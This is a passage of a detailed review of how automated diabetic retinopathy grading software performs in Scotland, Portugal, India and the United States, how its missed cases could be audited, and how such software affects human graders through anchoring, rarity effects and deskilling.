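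The combined sensitivity of the software and the later graders cannot exceed the software's own, however good those graders are. Only checking images the software cleared can raise this limit, and a small check does not raise it much. If graders who made no errors had read a random tenth of the images that iGradingM cleared, they would have found about four of the 41 misses and raised the sensitivity of the first stage to 93.7%.

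On these images, an average human grader was better than iGradingM on both measures. In the earlier study of 6,722 ordinary patients in Grampian, by contrast, the software found 90.5% of people with any retinopathy and human graders found 86.5%. One likely reason for the difference is that graders take more care in a test than in routine work. The choice of difficult images could also have lowered the software's performance more than the graders'. The Grampian result is probably the better guide to routine work, but neither study establishes whether software or human graders would do better with patients screened today.

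In the 2024 test, iGradingM had to detect any disease, even a single microaneurysm. The review does not give the severity of the 41 missed cases, which could all have been mild. The 93.0% sensitivity therefore cannot be compared with the London sensitivities for referable disease, and it does not show that iGradingM misses 7% of people who need hospital care.

### A newer grader that Scotland has not adopted

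The 2024 study mainly tested a possible successor to iGradingM. Fleming and colleagues trained a deep-learning grader on the Scottish programme's own photographs and grades from 2006 to 2016. On the difficult images, it raised fewer false alarms than iGradingM at the same sensitivity. At the human graders' sensitivity of 95.8%, its specificity was 78.1%, about three percentage points higher than theirs.

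They also ran it on about 950,000 screening visits by half of the people in the programme. It flagged 98.5% of the visits with referable disease, missing 348, and 96.6% of those with disease that called for an early recall, missing 588. A human grader would still have been needed for 43.8% of visits, compared with around 60% under iGradingM.

The results on routine visits are harder to interpret than those on the test images, because the reference standard was the final grade the programme had recorded. From 2011, if iGradingM cleared someone, its result was normally the final grade. The standard therefore favoured iGradingM, much as London's favoured the human graders. The new grader could be better than these figures suggest at finding disease that iGradingM misses, or it could miss some of the same disease, and there is no way to tell which from the routine records.

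WHO reported in 2020 that Scotland had begun work on more advanced AI grading. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, by March 2026 the deep-learning grader had no CE mark and was not on sale, and Scotland was still using iGradingM.

### Portugal

Pereira, Laureano and de Lima Neto (2021) found in *Five regions, five retinopathy screening programmes* that Portugal's five regional programmes differ a good deal. In the north, ophthalmologists read the photographs. The central region, which has screened people since 2001, added the software Retmarker to its human grading in 2011. Lisbon's regional health authority began a pilot in four groups of health centres in 2016 and later extended it.

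In the Lisbon scheme, Retmarker grades every set of photographs, and ophthalmologists read only those it flags for human review. Pereira and colleagues recommend automatic grading to avoid overloading ophthalmologists, and clearing sets this way must save them some work. The pathway they describe has no random human check of the sets Retmarker clears.

Two papers cited as evidence of Retmarker's accuracy report a sensitivity of 99.76% and a specificity of 99.49%. These numbers are hard to believe for routine screening. In the London test, Retmarker missed about one in six visits with referable disease. Differences in cameras, patients and software versions could explain part of the gap. But the central region counts even mild retinopathy as referable, which should make a high sensitivity harder to reach.

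Finding missed cases later would also be hard there. When Pereira and colleagues wrote, the central region had no computer system to run its screening programme. The regional authority asked each group of health centres for its data and compiled them in Excel.

Outcome studies from Portugal have not filled this gap. Coelho-Costa, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal*, followed 1,126 people whom the northern programme had referred to a hospital in Porto, and doctors there confirmed that 55.9% needed treatment or close follow-up. Ophthalmologists had read these photographs, so the result does not measure Retmarker's performance. The study also followed nobody with a negative result, so it cannot show whether the programme misses sight-threatening cases. Coelho-Costa and colleagues write that the many unnecessary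 referrals ensure that it does not, but a programme can refer too many healthy people and still miss sick ones.

People in their study had been screened about once every four years on average. If attendance is similar in Portugal's central region or Lisbon, someone whom Retmarker wrongly cleared could wait several years to be screened again, rather than the scheduled one.

### What years without a reported disaster can show

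Neither country appears to have published how many cases its software missed among the photographs it cleared in service. In 2021, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found signs that iGradingM performed well but little evidence about Scotland's experience of using it. Five years later, the committee's new reviewers found no study anywhere that measured whether automated grading had affected patients' sight.

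The long quiet period in Scotland still makes a gross failure unlikely. The 2024 study's figures imply that the programme handled about 170,000 visits a year. At the audit's rates, around 1,000 of those would involve proliferative disease. If iGradingM had missed half of these, it would have cleared some 500 people a year with the disease most likely to blind them. Many would have turned up in eye clinics with bleeding or sudden loss of sight soon after a clear result, and doctors would surely have noticed.

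Smaller failures would be much harder to see. At a sensitivity of 99% for proliferative disease, iGradingM would miss about ten people a year, and at 95%, about 50. Even at 95%, each of Scotland's 14 health boards would average only three or four missed cases a year, and no single clinic would see enough to suspect the software. The audit found no missed cases, but it included fewer than 200 people with proliferative disease, so the true sensitivity could be as low as about 98%.

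The audit predicts a steady number of missed maculopathy cases. At the audit's rate of 31 in 33,535, the software would clear about 160 people a year whom the programme should refer, or about 11 per health board. Most would come back after a year or two. If the software flagged them then, a grader would record maculopathy, which would look like new disease unless someone checked the earlier photographs. Scotland now offers people with suspected maculopathy a scan that detects swelling in the macula, but they have to be flagged first.

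Health boards must report screening incidents, but these reports have the same weakness, because somebody first has to realise that a clear result was wrong. Human grading has this problem too, so England's years of screening without a scandal are equally weak evidence that a single grader's normal results are correct. England does at least have a second person read a tenth of the photographs that the first grader calls normal.

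Scotland is unusually well placed to find out what its software misses, because it stores the photographs and results in a single national system and all its health boards share a diabetes register. England's local services, by contrast, use software from two suppliers. As a one-off check, Scottish graders could read a random 5,000 of the sets that iGradingM has cleared. They would expect to find about 15 missed cases if the audit's rate still held. Finding 30 or more would be strong evidence that the software had become worse or that the audit had underestimated the misses. Graders could also recheck the earlier photographs of everyone who has since developed proliferative disease.

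Even reassuring evidence about Scotland's safety record would apply mainly to iGradingM, the software it uses. Scotland takes one photograph of each eye and widens pupils only when necessary, and iGradingM clears people only if it finds no dots. The products London tested work differently, and several of them clear far more people.

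## India and the United States: sampled review after deployment, and clearance without review

In southern India, specialists have re-graded a random sample of photographs from a working service that uses software and published what the software missed. In the United States, software clears patients on the spot in primary-care clinics, and no specialist has to look at their photographs afterwards.

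### The quarterly sample in Tamil Nadu

Aravind Eye Hospitals, an Indian hospital group, has worked since 2018 with Google and Verily, a health company that grew out of Google. Their software, ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), has graded photographs of more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. It refers anyone who has moderate or worse retinopathy, signs of macular oedema (swelling of the macula), or an eye it cannot read. It therefore clears people with only mild retinopathy, whom the English proposal would send to a human grader.

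Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the checks in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Roughly once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, the team drew about 400 photographs at random from all the sites using the software. The published results cover Aravind, the largest user, with one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, less than 1% of the people screened. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20, all certified in the United States, graded each photograph, and the team kept only those on which they reached a consensus.

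The table gives the number of photographs in each grade. Severe retinopathy corresponds roughly to the worst cases of R2, and proliferative retinopathy to R3.

| | Specialists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 3,258 | 2,652 |
| Mild | 126 | 264 |
| Moderate | 411 | 417 |
| Severe | 37 | 123 |
| Proliferative | 109 | 134 |
| Ungradable | 596 | 947 |

The software cleared none of the 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease. It graded four of them as moderate, which still meant a referral. Its sensitivity for these two grades was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%.

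The specialists found sight-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, in 398 patients. The software would have cleared 3.7% of them, or about 15, and these misses involved the macula. If the other patients were like the sample, about 2,000 of the 600,000 would have been missed in this way. The true number could be lower, since the sample included only one eye per person and the other eye may have led to a referral.

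With no misses in 146 cases of severe disease, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the service has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, and 2% of 22,200 is about 450 people. Their main results give no miss rate for moderate retinopathy, which should also lead to a referral. In two earlier Indian tests that they list, Google's software detected 89% to 93% of moderate or worse disease.

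The consensus rule probably makes the software look better than it was, because the analysis leaves out photographs on which three specialists disagree, and these are likely to be hard for software as well. The graders also judged macular oedema from deposits visible in the photographs, without the scans that show swelling directly.

At many of the sites, ophthalmologists also assessed every patient, by examination at the large hospitals and by remote review at the smaller vision centres. Patients at the diabetes clinics had only photographs and a software grade, as most people would under the English proposal. The published results do not separate the three kinds of site. Where doctors saw everyone, Aravind's records could be checked for missed cases in far more patients than the sample included, although a doctor who knows the software's result may look less carefully.

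Having three people grade 400 photographs each quarter takes 4,800 readings a year. That is close to the 5,290 in the earlier example of checking a tenth of EyeArt's negatives at a London-sized centre, but these readers were specialists, who cost more than graders. At least a third of their work went on photographs that the software had flagged or could not read. In return, the team could measure false alarms as well as misses, and did not have to estimate sensitivity by scaling up from a sample of negatives.

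Brant and colleagues call the process costly without giving a figure, and recommend that the companies selling such software publish results like theirs. Google and Verily staff took part in the study, so the companies probably bore much of the cost. The companies were also helping to check their own product, whereas in England the screening service would read the audit sample.

### Clearance in an American clinic

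The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three systems to work without a human reader: LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. With LumineticsCore, a medical assistant in a primary-care clinic takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to a program on a remote server. If the program finds more-than-mild retinopathy or macular oedema, it recommends an appointment with an ophthalmologist. Otherwise, the patient should be tested again in 12 months. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, the system makes the diagnosis "without human oversight".

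Unlike England, the United States has no national screening programme, and fewer than two thirds of adults with diabetes there have the recommended eye examinations, according to Retinal Physician. Some of the Americans whom software wrongly clears would therefore have had no examination without it, whereas in England a person would have read their photographs.

IDx-DR was the first of the three to get FDA authorisation, in 2018, after a trial with 900 participants. A specialist reading centre used wider photographs and scans of the macula to decide who had the disease. The software detected 87.2% of cases of more-than-mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of the people without it. EyeArt, authorised in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.5%.

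Eye doctors did surprisingly badly against the same kind of standard. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* compares EyeArt with ophthalmologists who examined patients through widened pupils. Of 207 eyes with more-than-mild disease, EyeArt cleared seven and could not read another 11. General ophthalmologists recognised the disease in only 35 of the 170 such eyes they examined, and retina specialists in 22 of 37. The doctors raised almost no false alarms, while EyeArt flagged 12% to 14% of the eyes with mild or no disease. A doctor may well see a single small haemorrhage without thinking it worth recording, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much serious disease the doctors overlooked.

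AEYE-DS, the newest of the three, needs only one photograph of each eye and also works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials in which its sensitivity was 92% or 93% and its specificity between 89% and 94%. About nine in ten participants did not need drops. Several authors work for the company that makes the system. The paper's total of more than 1,200 patients counts 317 people twice, because the second trial re-tested people from the first with a different camera, so fewer than 900 different people took part.

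Trials of this size include few people with the disease. In the first AEYE-DS trial, the software detected 53 of 57 cases, a sensitivity of 93%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 83% to 97%. The company had set a minimum of 82%. The software detected everyone with more advanced retinopathy, but the trial had too few cases overall to show how often it would miss the rare ones that threaten sight soonest.

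Results outside the trials have varied widely. Later studies of IDx-DR in the Netherlands, Germany and Spain found sensitivities from 65% to 100%. They used different cameras and different standards for deciding who had the disease, so part of the variation has little to do with the software. But a clinic that buys the system cannot assume it will get the 87% sensitivity found in the trial.

It is hard to tell how many patients American clinics now screen this way. Brant and colleagues cite 3,440 uses of the billing code for AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023, in a database covering 107 million patients. That count omits later tests and any that a clinic did not bill under that code. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that LumineticsCore and EyeArt account for less than 0.1% of American screenings, though they have an interest in describing their competitors as failures. The maker of LumineticsCore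 reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Both claims could be true if most of those clinics rarely use it.

### The patients nobody examined at Stanford

A screening programme at seven clinics linked to Stanford University best illustrates what a clinic can learn about its missed cases. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's first year with IDx-DR. The software processed 1,222 screening visits. It gave a result for 776 and could not read the photographs from the other 446, mainly because the clinics did not use pupil-dilating drops.

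Checking whether a result was right required examining the patient. Retina specialists at Stanford examined 180 people, but the software had been unable to read the photographs of 100 of them, which left 80 with both a software result and an examination. The first column of the table is an estimate based on the 19% of readable visits that the software flagged.

| Software result | Visits | Examined | Disease confirmed |
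|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 147 | 44 | 21 |
| Cleared | about 629 | 36 | 1 |

Among the 80, the software detected 21 of the 22 people with more-than-mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 95.5%. This figure is misleading because the specialists examined 30% of the people the software flagged but only 6% of those it cleared. Most people with the disease had a reason to see a specialist if the software flagged them, but not if it missed them. Statisticians use the term verification bias when the results that get checked differ from those that don't.

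One can make a rough correction by assuming that the people examined in each row were typical of that row. About 70 of the 147 flagged patients and about 17 of the 629 cleared ones would then have the disease, which gives a sensitivity of 70 out of 87, or 80%.

The corrected sensitivity of 80% rests on one missed case among 36 cleared patients who saw a specialist. With a sample that small, the true rate of missed cases among all cleared patients could be anywhere from below 0.1% to 14.5%, which puts the sensitivity between 43% and 99%. The 36 may also have been atypical, because people who see a specialist despite a clear result probably have more eye trouble than those who don't. If so, 80% is too low.

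Dow and colleagues acknowledge that the people examined were not randomly selected, and warn that this may exaggerate how often a flagged patient had the disease. The reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee rated the comparison at high risk of bias in every category they assessed. They also noted that one of the researchers held stock in a company that sells such software.

In the one known miss, the patient had a haemorrhage towards the edge of the retina. Human readers who looked at the same photographs did not find it either, and no amount of re-reading would have revealed the error, because the haemorrhage was outside the area the photographs covered.

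Dow's team had two retina specialists re-read the photographs from 199 visits, with a third to settle disagreements. The sample included a random 77 visits whose patients had not come in for an examination. Where the readings could be compared with an examination, the readers had recognised only 16 of 23 people with the disease. In four of five cases that the readers missed and the software caught, the photographs showed tiny haemorrhages or microaneurysms. An audit by similar readers, working from photographs taken without drops, could therefore overlook many of the software's misses.

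Dow's team recommends that a specialist read only the photographs that the software flags or cannot grade, leaving the cleared ones unread. In their data, this would have cut false alarms from 23 to about one. Sensitivity would have stayed at 95.5%, because the specialist would not see the cases that the software had wrongly cleared. Scotland's later graders cannot catch a case that iGradingM clears for the same reason.

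### Other ways a missed case might come to light

Later American studies have mostly followed the patients whom software flagged. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023), also from Stanford, calculates follow-up rates for people who screened positive. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) covers 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics, where a positive or inconclusive software result led to a referral and a negative one did not. Both studies measure whether patients reach an eye doctor, which does not require examining the people with clear results.

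Information about flagged patients is also incomplete. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* cites earlier work in which 30% to 75% of patients attended the recommended appointment after this kind of screening. A clinic may therefore never learn whether the result was correct for half of the patients it flags.

Studies can avoid the problem by examining everyone, whatever the software's result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compares the software with an ophthalmologist's examination and reports that its sensitivity was highest, at 94.4%, for severe retinopathy. That figure excludes patients whose photographs the software could not analyse. A study like this measures accuracy once, in one place, and would not show whether the software had become less accurate a year later.

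The FDA also collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a reporting system built for devices in general captures the faults of AI devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts the reports into 27 categories of device problem, one of which is software.

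A wrongly cleared patient is unlikely to appear in such a database, because somebody would first have to realise that the clear result was wrong. The same is true of incident reports in Scotland. There appears to be no published count of missed retinopathy from these reports, and a low count would be weak evidence of safety.

### What each arrangement would notice if accuracy fell

A typical quarterly draw in India added about 250 photographs from Aravind to the published sample. About 22 of them showed sight-threatening disease, and the software would have missed fewer than one of these on average. If it began to miss four times as many, a rule to investigate any draw with three or more misses would detect the change after about five months on average, plus the time specialists need to grade the draw. The rule would also produce a false alarm about once in five years.

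Missed cases of severe and proliferative disease would take longer to detect, since each draw contains only about eight people with disease that advanced. If the software started clearing 5% of such cases, the first one would appear in the sample after about nine months. By then, the software would have cleared about 180 people with the disease across the whole service.

The Indian results make a large, lasting failure unlikely. If the software had cleared a tenth of the severe and proliferative cases for a whole year, there would have been only about a 3% chance that none of those mistakes appeared in the sample. If the same failure had lasted one quarter, the chance would have been 43%. Faults at a single clinic would be nearly impossible to detect, because each site contributed about 100 photographs in four and a half years, and only about three of those showed severe or proliferative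 disease.

Outsiders would learn of a problem even later, since the last photographs date from July 2023 and the paper appeared in March 2025. It gives one set of figures for the whole period, which can hide bad quarters and differences between patients. In a Thai study that Brant and colleagues cite, the same software detected 95.0% of sight-threatening disease at people's first screening and 90.1% at their second, up to two years later. This may be because the first screening removes people with long-standing, obvious disease. A service with many new patients could then have good overall figures while detecting a smaller share of the disease in returning patients.

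An American clinic has no human-checked sample, but it can see how many patients the software flags. At Stanford, human readers had found more-than-mild disease at 5.6% of readable visits. After the switch to IDx-DR the share rose to 19%, and the increase was visible from the first month. A loss of sensitivity would be much harder to spot. If sensitivity fell by 20 percentage points from the corrected 80%, the seven clinics together would see about 11 positive results a month instead of 12, and it would take well over a year to distinguish the drop from chance.

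The clinic might even think the software had improved. When software flags disease less readily, false alarms usually fall faster than correct ones, so ophthalmologists confirm a larger share of the referrals they see. In the German test of RetCAD, 37% of flagged patients had referable disease at the lowest threshold, compared with 69% at the manufacturer's. An ophthalmologist who saw only the referrals would prefer the manufacturer's threshold, even though the software missed more than four times as many cases at that setting.

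A single American clinic could not fix this by copying the English sample. A random tenth of the cleared visits at all seven Stanford clinics would yield about 63 sets of photographs a year, with perhaps two missed cases. Manufacturers are better placed to collect a large enough sample. LumineticsCore already sends every photograph to a central system, so its maker could, with the clinics' permission, draw 400 readable sets a quarter from the whole country, as the Indian team does. At Stanford's estimated rates, each draw would include about nine missed cases. To find disease outside the photographs, someone would also have to invite a random group of cleared patients for a full eye examination.

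## Studies of human graders who work alongside software

Checking a random sample reveals the cases the software missed only if the graders recognise the disease. English graders do this well now, but they work without software. Dividing the work between software and graders as proposed would change which photographs the graders see, and perhaps what they know about a set of photographs before they open it.

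### How well graders detect proliferative disease now

Rudnicka and colleagues looked at 5,773 visits to two London programmes between March 2014 and December 2022 that ended with a final grade of active proliferative retinopathy (R3A). Primary graders had classed 96.4% of these visits as referable. This percentage was almost the same in both programmes but varied clearly with the patient's age.

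| Age | Visits with R3A | Primary grader chose a referable grade |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 308 | 99.4% |
| 30 to 44 | 961 | 97.7% |
| 45 to 59 | 2,347 | 97.4% |
| 60 to 74 | 1,661 | 95.1% |
| 75 and over | 496 | 91.7% |

People aged 75 and over accounted for 9% of the cases and 20% of those graded too low. Most software also misses more disease in this age group, so the checkers would be weakest on the patients whose disease the software is most likely to miss.

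These figures, like the other London figures for primary graders, leave out disease that nobody recorded, so they make the graders look more accurate than they are. But under the main proposal, secondary graders would read the audit sample, and they usually have more experience. Standards also differ between countries. In Thailand's national programme, graders detected only 74% of referable disease, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*.

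A grader who chooses too low a grade would do more harm in the audit sample than now. In the London data for 2021 and 2022, primary graders classed 95.2% of R3A cases as referable but recorded at least some retinopathy in 98.0%. Today a second reader can correct a grade that is too low, but in the pathway Macdonald and colleagues describe, a set of photographs cleared by the AI goes to arbitration only if the checker calls it referable. If the checker saw a few haemorrhages in a referable case and recorded R1, the patient would return to routine screening and nobody would count the software's miss. A service could avoid this by arbitrating every sampled set in which the checker finds any retinopathy. In the earlier example of 100,000 people and EyeArt, this would add about 340 readings a year.

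### Anchoring on the software's result

Anchoring is the tendency to rely on information received before making one's own judgement. The best evidence on anchoring from a working eye screening service comes from Navarre in Spain, where four specially trained family doctors read the photographs first and refer some patients to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, the doctors have seen the recommendation of a program called NaIA-RD before assessing each set of photographs. If they accept it, the computer writes the report, which gives them a small reason to agree.

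Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, compared 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened after it. Agreement between the doctors and the software, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The study had no control group, and picture quality changed over the period, but the doctors probably did move towards the software's recommendations.

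Depending on the doctor, they accepted 94.6% to 99.9% of the software's negative results and 23% to 87% of its referrals. High agreement on negatives is natural when most of them are correct, so it doesn't prove anchoring. For an audit sample, it matters most whether the doctors noticed when a negative was wrong.

The doctors overruled 180 of the software's roughly 16,800 negatives. The ophthalmologists found moderate retinopathy in only two of those patients and nothing worse, apart from one severe grade that turned out to be a data error. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the software could safely do the first reading alone. But the result would look the same if the software and the doctors had both missed many of the same cases. In a comparison of 122 screening decisions, the doctors detected only 43% of referable disease, against 94% for the software.

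A rough estimate shows why two is suspiciously low. If one in ten of the 22,962 patients had referable disease, and the software missed 7.5% of it, as in its main accuracy test, there would have been about 170 missed cases to find. The test counted eyes rather than patients, and a patient with disease in both eyes has two chances of being flagged, so the real number may have been much lower. Still, an audit that finds almost no missed cases is reassuring only if someone has measured how well the auditors detect disease.

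*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which Google researchers found that software can help readers grade more accurately. Nine ophthalmologists each graded 1,804 retinal images, and for each image they saw no software result, the software's grade, or the grade with a map of the areas that had influenced it. On images with disease, readers chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the software's grade and 61.5% with the map as well. The software alone scored 57.5%. Readers shown only the software's grade did about as well as the software, as one would expect if they often copied it.

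Help of this kind can make graders less accurate when the software is wrong. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that accuracy fell for patients without retinopathy, although Ophthalmology 360, a trade publication, reports that specificity for moderate or worse disease remained high. The averages also combine images the software graded correctly with images it graded wrongly, and only the wrongly graded ones resemble a missed case in an audit sample.

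Experiments that isolate the effect of wrong advice come mainly from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

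Wrong advice reduced accuracy much less in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays. Accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students. These readers answered before they saw the software's result and could then change their answer. That may explain much of the difference, though the images and tasks differed too.

The mammography figures are too extreme to apply directly to eye screening. Mammogram ratings have several categories with uncertain boundaries, so readers can easily accept a neighbouring category that the software suggests, while someone checking photographs the AI has cleared mostly has to notice whether there is damage. But the software in the experiment was wrong on 30% of the later cases, and EyeArt would be wrong about referable disease in only one sampled set in 235. Checkers would have much better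 reason to trust EyeArt, and could be even less willing to disagree with it.

Graders also differ widely in how they respond to software. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* reports that in a hospital department where endocrinologists graded retinal photographs with software, agreement between the doctors and the software ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.65. The average effect measured in one group of graders may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in another.

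### Missing disease because it is rare

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

The best test with medical staff comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing nothing new about them except that cancer was now common, and missed 12% of the cancers.

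One earlier experiment found no such effect. In *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality between 2% and 28%, and readers' accuracy did not change significantly. However, the researchers measured accuracy across all possible thresholds for reporting an abnormality. If rarity mainly makes readers less willing to report what they see, that measure would hardly change even if they missed more abnormalities.

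Only 0.4% of the sets in EyeArt's audit sample would show referable disease. If this rarity reduced detection as much as Evans and colleagues found, graders reading the sample by itself would find about 15 of the 22 cases in it that EyeArt missed, compared with 19 if disease were common.

The true loss is probably smaller, because retinal graders look for more than referable disease. About 6% of the sample would have background retinopathy, so checkers would regularly see small haemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are also the most common signs in eyes with worse disease. Checkers are at greater risk of missing rare signs, such as new vessels in an eye with little other damage, because they might go a year or more without seeing one in the sample.

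### When most of the work is abnormal or falsely flagged

The sets that the software flags would show disease more often than the sets graders read now. In the London example, about a third of the sets that primary graders open today show some retinopathy, and an eighth show referable disease. Among the sets EyeArt flagged, more than 60% would show some retinopathy and about a quarter would be referable. Abnormal sets probably take longer to read, because the grader has to find and record each feature, so halving the number of sets would save less than half the time.

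Longer spells of demanding work might tire graders, but a trial in English breast screening is mildly reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms*, studied 1.2 million women, with two people reading each woman's mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's mammograms. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. But more than 99% of the women had no cancer, so the trial is weak evidence about how graders would cope with hours of mostly abnormal photographs.

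Frequent flags could also make graders refer patients too readily. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which software had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable when they read them without the software's marks, and 23% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers called the same share unremarkable both times.

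The reverse happened in Navarre. The share of patients whom the software proposed to refer rose to about 35% in 2020 and 2021, mainly because more pictures were too poor for it to read. The doctors tried to grade pictures they would once have rejected and did not refer more people, which spared the ophthalmologists a lot of work. But some of the doctors also seem to have dismissed correct proposals to refer. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier results reread 328 sets of pictures from those years that the software had flagged and a doctor had graded as mild. In 306 of them (93%), she or he agreed with the software that the patient needed referral.

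English graders could therefore become too ready either to refer patients or to dismiss the software's flags. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review found only limited evidence on how secondary graders respond to additional referrals from software, and calls for an in-service evaluation to measure it. If secondary graders became only slightly too ready to refer, the damage would be modest. EyeArt would flag about 34,900 people without referable disease in the example, so wrongly calling an extra 1% of them referable would send about 350 more sets to the referral outcome grader, who could still reject them. Becoming too ready to dismiss flags would be worse, because under the replacement proposal no second human reader would see the dismissed sets.

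### Loss of practice

The most direct evidence that using AI can weaken a medical skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to point out growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

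The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The parallel with retinal grading is also imperfect. The endoscopists had a live aid that drew their attention to growths, and they may have stopped searching as hard without it. Retinal graders who never saw the software's results could not come to depend on them in this way, though they would risk getting too little practice.

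North East London has 40 graders, who in the example make about 140,000 primary and secondary readings a year, or 3,500 each. If EyeArt replaced the primary graders, they would make about 52,000, or 1,300 each. With MONA they would make about 30,000, or 750 each, which is below the 1,000 sets a year that most graders must read to stay in practice. The obvious response is to employ fewer graders, since the change is meant to save their time. But if a fault then forced the service to switch the software off, it would need nearly three times as many readings as its remaining staff were used to making, and it might also have to reread months of old photographs.

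Replacing primary graders with software would also remove the job in which people now gain the experience to become secondary graders. Using software as a filter would keep that job, but primary graders would have fewer normal sets to learn from. That shortage is the easiest of these problems to solve, because programmes have stored millions of normal photographs with human grades.

Services should be more careful about using software to train graders. *The effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based automated grading and training system* evaluates a program meant to teach people to detect retinopathy. In a test on 2,766 photographs, the program graded three of the 88 that showed proliferative disease as "no retinopathy". Trainees who learned from such grades could learn to miss the same cases as the software, which would make them poor at auditing it.

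### Hiding the result and mixing the sample

The simplest protection against anchoring is to hide the software's result from graders. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that graders who can't see it might perform as they do now, but nobody appears to have tested this in an English-style pathway. An in-service evaluation could test it cheaply by showing the result for a random half of the sets and hiding it for the rest.

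A compromise is to have graders record their own grade before they see the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. That independence is useful for an audit, but for flagged sets it could lose some of the improvement that Taly and colleagues found.

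Hiding the software's result from graders achieves little if they read the sample as a separate batch, because they would know the software had cleared every set in it. Mixing the sampled sets with the flagged ones removes that clue and makes disease common in the queue. The table uses the London example of 100,000 people a year.

| | EyeArt | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the software flags | 47,100 | 22,300 |
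| AI-negatives in the sample | 5,290 | 7,770 |
| Referable disease if graders read the sample alone | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Referable disease in the mixed queue | 23% | 36% |
| Share of the queue's normal sets that come from the sample | 22% | 69% |

The last row shows how well the mixing would disguise the sample. EyeArt raises many false alarms, so a normal-looking set would usually be one the software had flagged, and the grader would have reason to search it carefully. MONA raises few, which saves work, but a normal-looking set would then probably be an AI-negative, and graders might learn to recognise these audit sets and pass over them quickly.

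The order of the queue can also reveal the software's result to graders. In Navarre, doctors can sort their list by the software's estimate of how likely each patient is to need referral, which helps them reach urgent cases sooner. A service that wanted to keep this benefit without letting graders recognise the sample could send the few highest-scoring sets of photographs to a separate urgent queue and shuffle the rest.

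### Planted cases and regular tests

A service could plant known cases to correct its estimate of the software's misses, much as Evans and colleagues did in a busy hospital. In eye screening, the dummy records would need a believable age and vision result, because graders can see both, and the service would have to remove them before sending any letters.

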